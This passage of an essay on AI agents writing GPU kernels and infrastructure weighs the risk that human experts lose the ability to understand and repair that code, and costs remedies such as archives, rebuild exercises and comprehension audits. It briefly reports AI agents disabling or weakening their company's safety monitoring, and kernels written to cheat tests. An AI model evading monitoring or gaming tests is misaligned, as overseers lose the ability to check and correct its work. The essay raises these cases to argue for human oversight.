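By this standard, a kernel that agents wrote and nobody read is dead from the start. But Naur's evidence was a few cases involving large programs, one about 200,000 lines long. An attention kernel can be 430 lines, and outsiders have recovered much of Nvidia's undocumented instruction encoding from compiled programs alone. The argument is therefore stronger for compilers and cluster software than for single kernels.

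*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose understanding without anyone wanting that to happen. When people expect AI to take over a task, companies and workers stop investing in the skill before AI can fully do the work, which makes them depend on AI sooner. Some kernel writers already expect this. Hazy Research's *Retire the Abstractions* (2026) predicts that agents will replace specialized CUDA languages, including the laboratory's own ThunderKittens, probably in 2027. A student who believes this has less reason to learn one of these languages. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whole economies and states, and it describes a mechanism without measuring how fast skills disappear.

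### The evidence for each step

To show that agents write most of the infrastructure, companies would have to publish the share of their production kernels and compiler code that agents wrote, ideally weighted by GPU time. They publish only totals for all code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The evidence for kernels consists of individual cases, such as Anthropic's port to AMD's chips and the contest entries from UW SyFI.

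A decline in understanding is harder to establish, because it would take repeated tests of what engineers can explain without AI. Truck factors no longer help much, because people now commit code that agents wrote. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that giving more weight to carefully reviewed commits would not fix this. The paper predicts that some systems with a healthy truck factor will turn out to have nobody who can fix them when they fail.

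Bodkin and colleagues studied the public AI projects of 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The fall in both groups could reflect AI use that the researchers did not detect, or longer changes. Comments are also an indirect measure of understanding, because a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. The paper also cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which AI use impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging as they learned a new programming library. These experiments are better evidence that AI use reduces understanding, but the developers were learners, not GPU experts.

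According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which is a reason to want people who can understand such systems without relying on AI. Companies could also lose access to AI. A fault in low-level software could cause this more directly than an international pause, which might stop only the training of new models and leave existing agents running. Agents run on the kernels they would have to repair, so a company might need to use another company's agents, and that would not work if both companies used the faulty software.

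Only a timed rebuild like the one proposed earlier could show whether the remaining experts would fail.

All four steps also have to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%. That would still be high for a serious harm, but the 70% is only an illustration.

### Objections and replies

A small pool of experts is not alarming by itself, because the pool was always small. About two-thirds of the popular projects that Avelino and colleagues studied depended on one or two people, and software survived. Only Nvidia's staff have ever been able to repair `ptxas`. But there is now more code per expert. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code would need the whole working day to review eight times as much at the same pace. In the past, someone had also usually understood each piece of code when writing it, so a successor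 often had a person to ask.

Kernels are easier to test than most software. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes kernel optimization as verifiable, and good tests catch most faults. Tests can still miss some, such as precision errors, and Osmani notes in *Comprehension Debt* (2026) that nobody can write a test for behavior they never thought to specify. Compilers and recovery software are harder to test, and a failed test doesn't explain how to repair the code. So testing greatly reduces the risk of undetected faults in kernels but does less to make up for lost repair skills.

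Engineers can go back to archived versions of their code as long as nobody needs to change it, since, as Naur observed, a program can keep running after the people who understood it have left. But the fastest kernels don't carry over well to new chips. FlashAttention-3, for example, can't run on Blackwell, so engineers would need to keep the old chips as well as the old code.

A different AI system could do the checking, which is a strong reply when people distrust one company's model and have reason to trust another's. AI reviewers already catch faults that people miss. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. But that result measures what AI adds to human work, so it doesn't show how well AI would do alone.

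In *If AI Writes All the Code, What Do the Programmers Do?*, Skarupke (2026), a software engineer, describes what people still contributed to one such check. He had an AI fix a matrix kernel that was slow on certain inputs. A second AI warned that the fix overwrote data that later work might reuse, which would matter only if the GPU ran work out of order. Skarupke thought this unlikely, but the first AI also raised the concern, so they changed the code to prevent the problem. A review program then found that the original kernel already relied on the work running in order. Skarupke read the code, decided to accept that assumption, and simplified the fix.

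The job took about four days instead of an estimated five. Skarupke thought the result was more careful than it would have been without AI, but understood the kernel less well than after doing the work alone. A team with nobody able to read the kernel would have had to let one AI settle the dispute. Skarupke thinks AI could plausibly take over this judgment within a year. If so, people would lose practice at it and become less able to tell whether the AI was right.

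In an emergency, a company could mostly get by with simpler, slower kernels. A short Triton kernel comes close to cuBLAS on matrix multiplication. Attention would slow down more, since a Triton version can take 2.7 times as long as FlashAttention-4. If attention took half of a server's time, the same work would take 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.85 times as long, so the server could still handle about 54% of its usual traffic. A company could tolerate that for a few weeks, but it might be reluctant to switch kernels on a mere suspicion if its competitors kept running at full speed. Simple kernels also don't help if the fault is in the compiler or in the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.

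### Three different harms

Undetected faults and tampering can do damage without any emergency. A wrong kernel could distort a model's answers or its safety tests while everyone still trusted the agents that wrote it. Experts therefore have to look for faults while everything seems fine, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. She proposed automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. If the code is public, fairly few experts are needed, because one reader's discovery protects every user. There is less evidence for tampering than for faults. The cheating kernels that Databricks and Zhang et al. caught were written to pass a test, not to sabotage a system.

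Slow recovery is the harm that best fits the four-step argument. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Without AI, such a failure would last days, and longer if engineers had lost practice. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An expert returning to code that agents had been changing for a year would need far longer. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) predicts that companies that hollow out their staff may keep up their output while losing the ability to recover. Companies have a strong reason to prevent this, since 16,384 idle GPUs cost about $1.2 million a day at $3 per GPU-hour.

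Concentrated power would be a problem even if the agents were perfectly reliable. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026) distinguishes access (the ability to generate code) from control (the ability to inspect, maintain and govern it). Agents give many more people access to kernels, but control may pass to the few companies whose employees understand the system. Those companies could then decide whose faults to fix, and regulators would have few independent experts to ask. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Engineers have less power to refuse a bad order if their company doesn't need them. But agents can also spread control. Stapleton, for example, used them to replace most of Nvidia's software on one chip. The harm therefore depends heavily on who can use the best agents.

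### What the remedies would cost

Published costs for most of these remedies are hard to find. The estimates below are based on assumed costs of $400,000 a year for an experienced engineer, including overheads, and $3 per GPU-hour.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Harm it reduces most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived working stacks | $1.2 million a year | Slow recovery | Needs old chips, and teaches nobody |
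| Rebuild exercises | $130,000 to $650,000 each | Slow recovery | Covers only the faults that organizers plan |
| Funded maintainers | $8 million a year for 20 people | Undetected faults, concentrated power | Employers can hire them away |
| Open instruction sets | Little to publish, but a possible commercial loss | Undetected faults, concentrated power | Chip makers have to agree |

The archive estimate covers one engineer and four eight-GPU machines, each with a different type of chip. The engineer would have to run the old software regularly, since an untested archive may not work. A company could store its own code this way without anyone's permission, so this remedy is the easiest to start.

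A rebuild exercise would take four engineers a month at the low estimate, and the high estimate adds two weeks on 512 GPUs. If Naur was right that understanding comes from solving the problem, an exercise preserves more of it than an archive does. Bainbridge similarly proposed that factory operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. Organizers of kernel exercises should therefore change the planted faults every time.

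Maintainers do this work every day, so they are the best protection against slow loss of skill. Twenty maintainers could look after a few critical public libraries, but they could not replace a missing generation of experts. Replacing the 64 newcomers lost each year in the earlier supply model would mean supporting 384 trainees at a time, each for six years. At $200,000 per trainee per year, this would cost about $77 million a year, roughly the price of renting 100,000 GPUs for 11 days. Companies have less reason to pay for independent experts than for their own, so governments or foundations would probably have to fund some of them.

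Nvidia already has descriptions of its machine code, so publishing them should take little work. Outsiders could then check `ptxas` without first decoding its output, though they still could not repair it. Nvidia might lose some business to rival compilers and might find it harder to change the instructions with each GPU generation. AMD publishes descriptions of its own machine code and still competes.

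None of these remedies measures whether people understand the code a company is using now. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. Kernels that no person had read would probably fail. If people couldn't explain a quarter of a company's work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75^17 is about 0.99. If they couldn't explain 5% of it, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

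Seventeen audits a quarter, each taking five people two days, would require about three full-time staff, or $1.2 million a year. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a laboratory. The auditors would need to know as much as the engineers they questioned, so audits of kernels and compilers would draw on the same small pool of experts.
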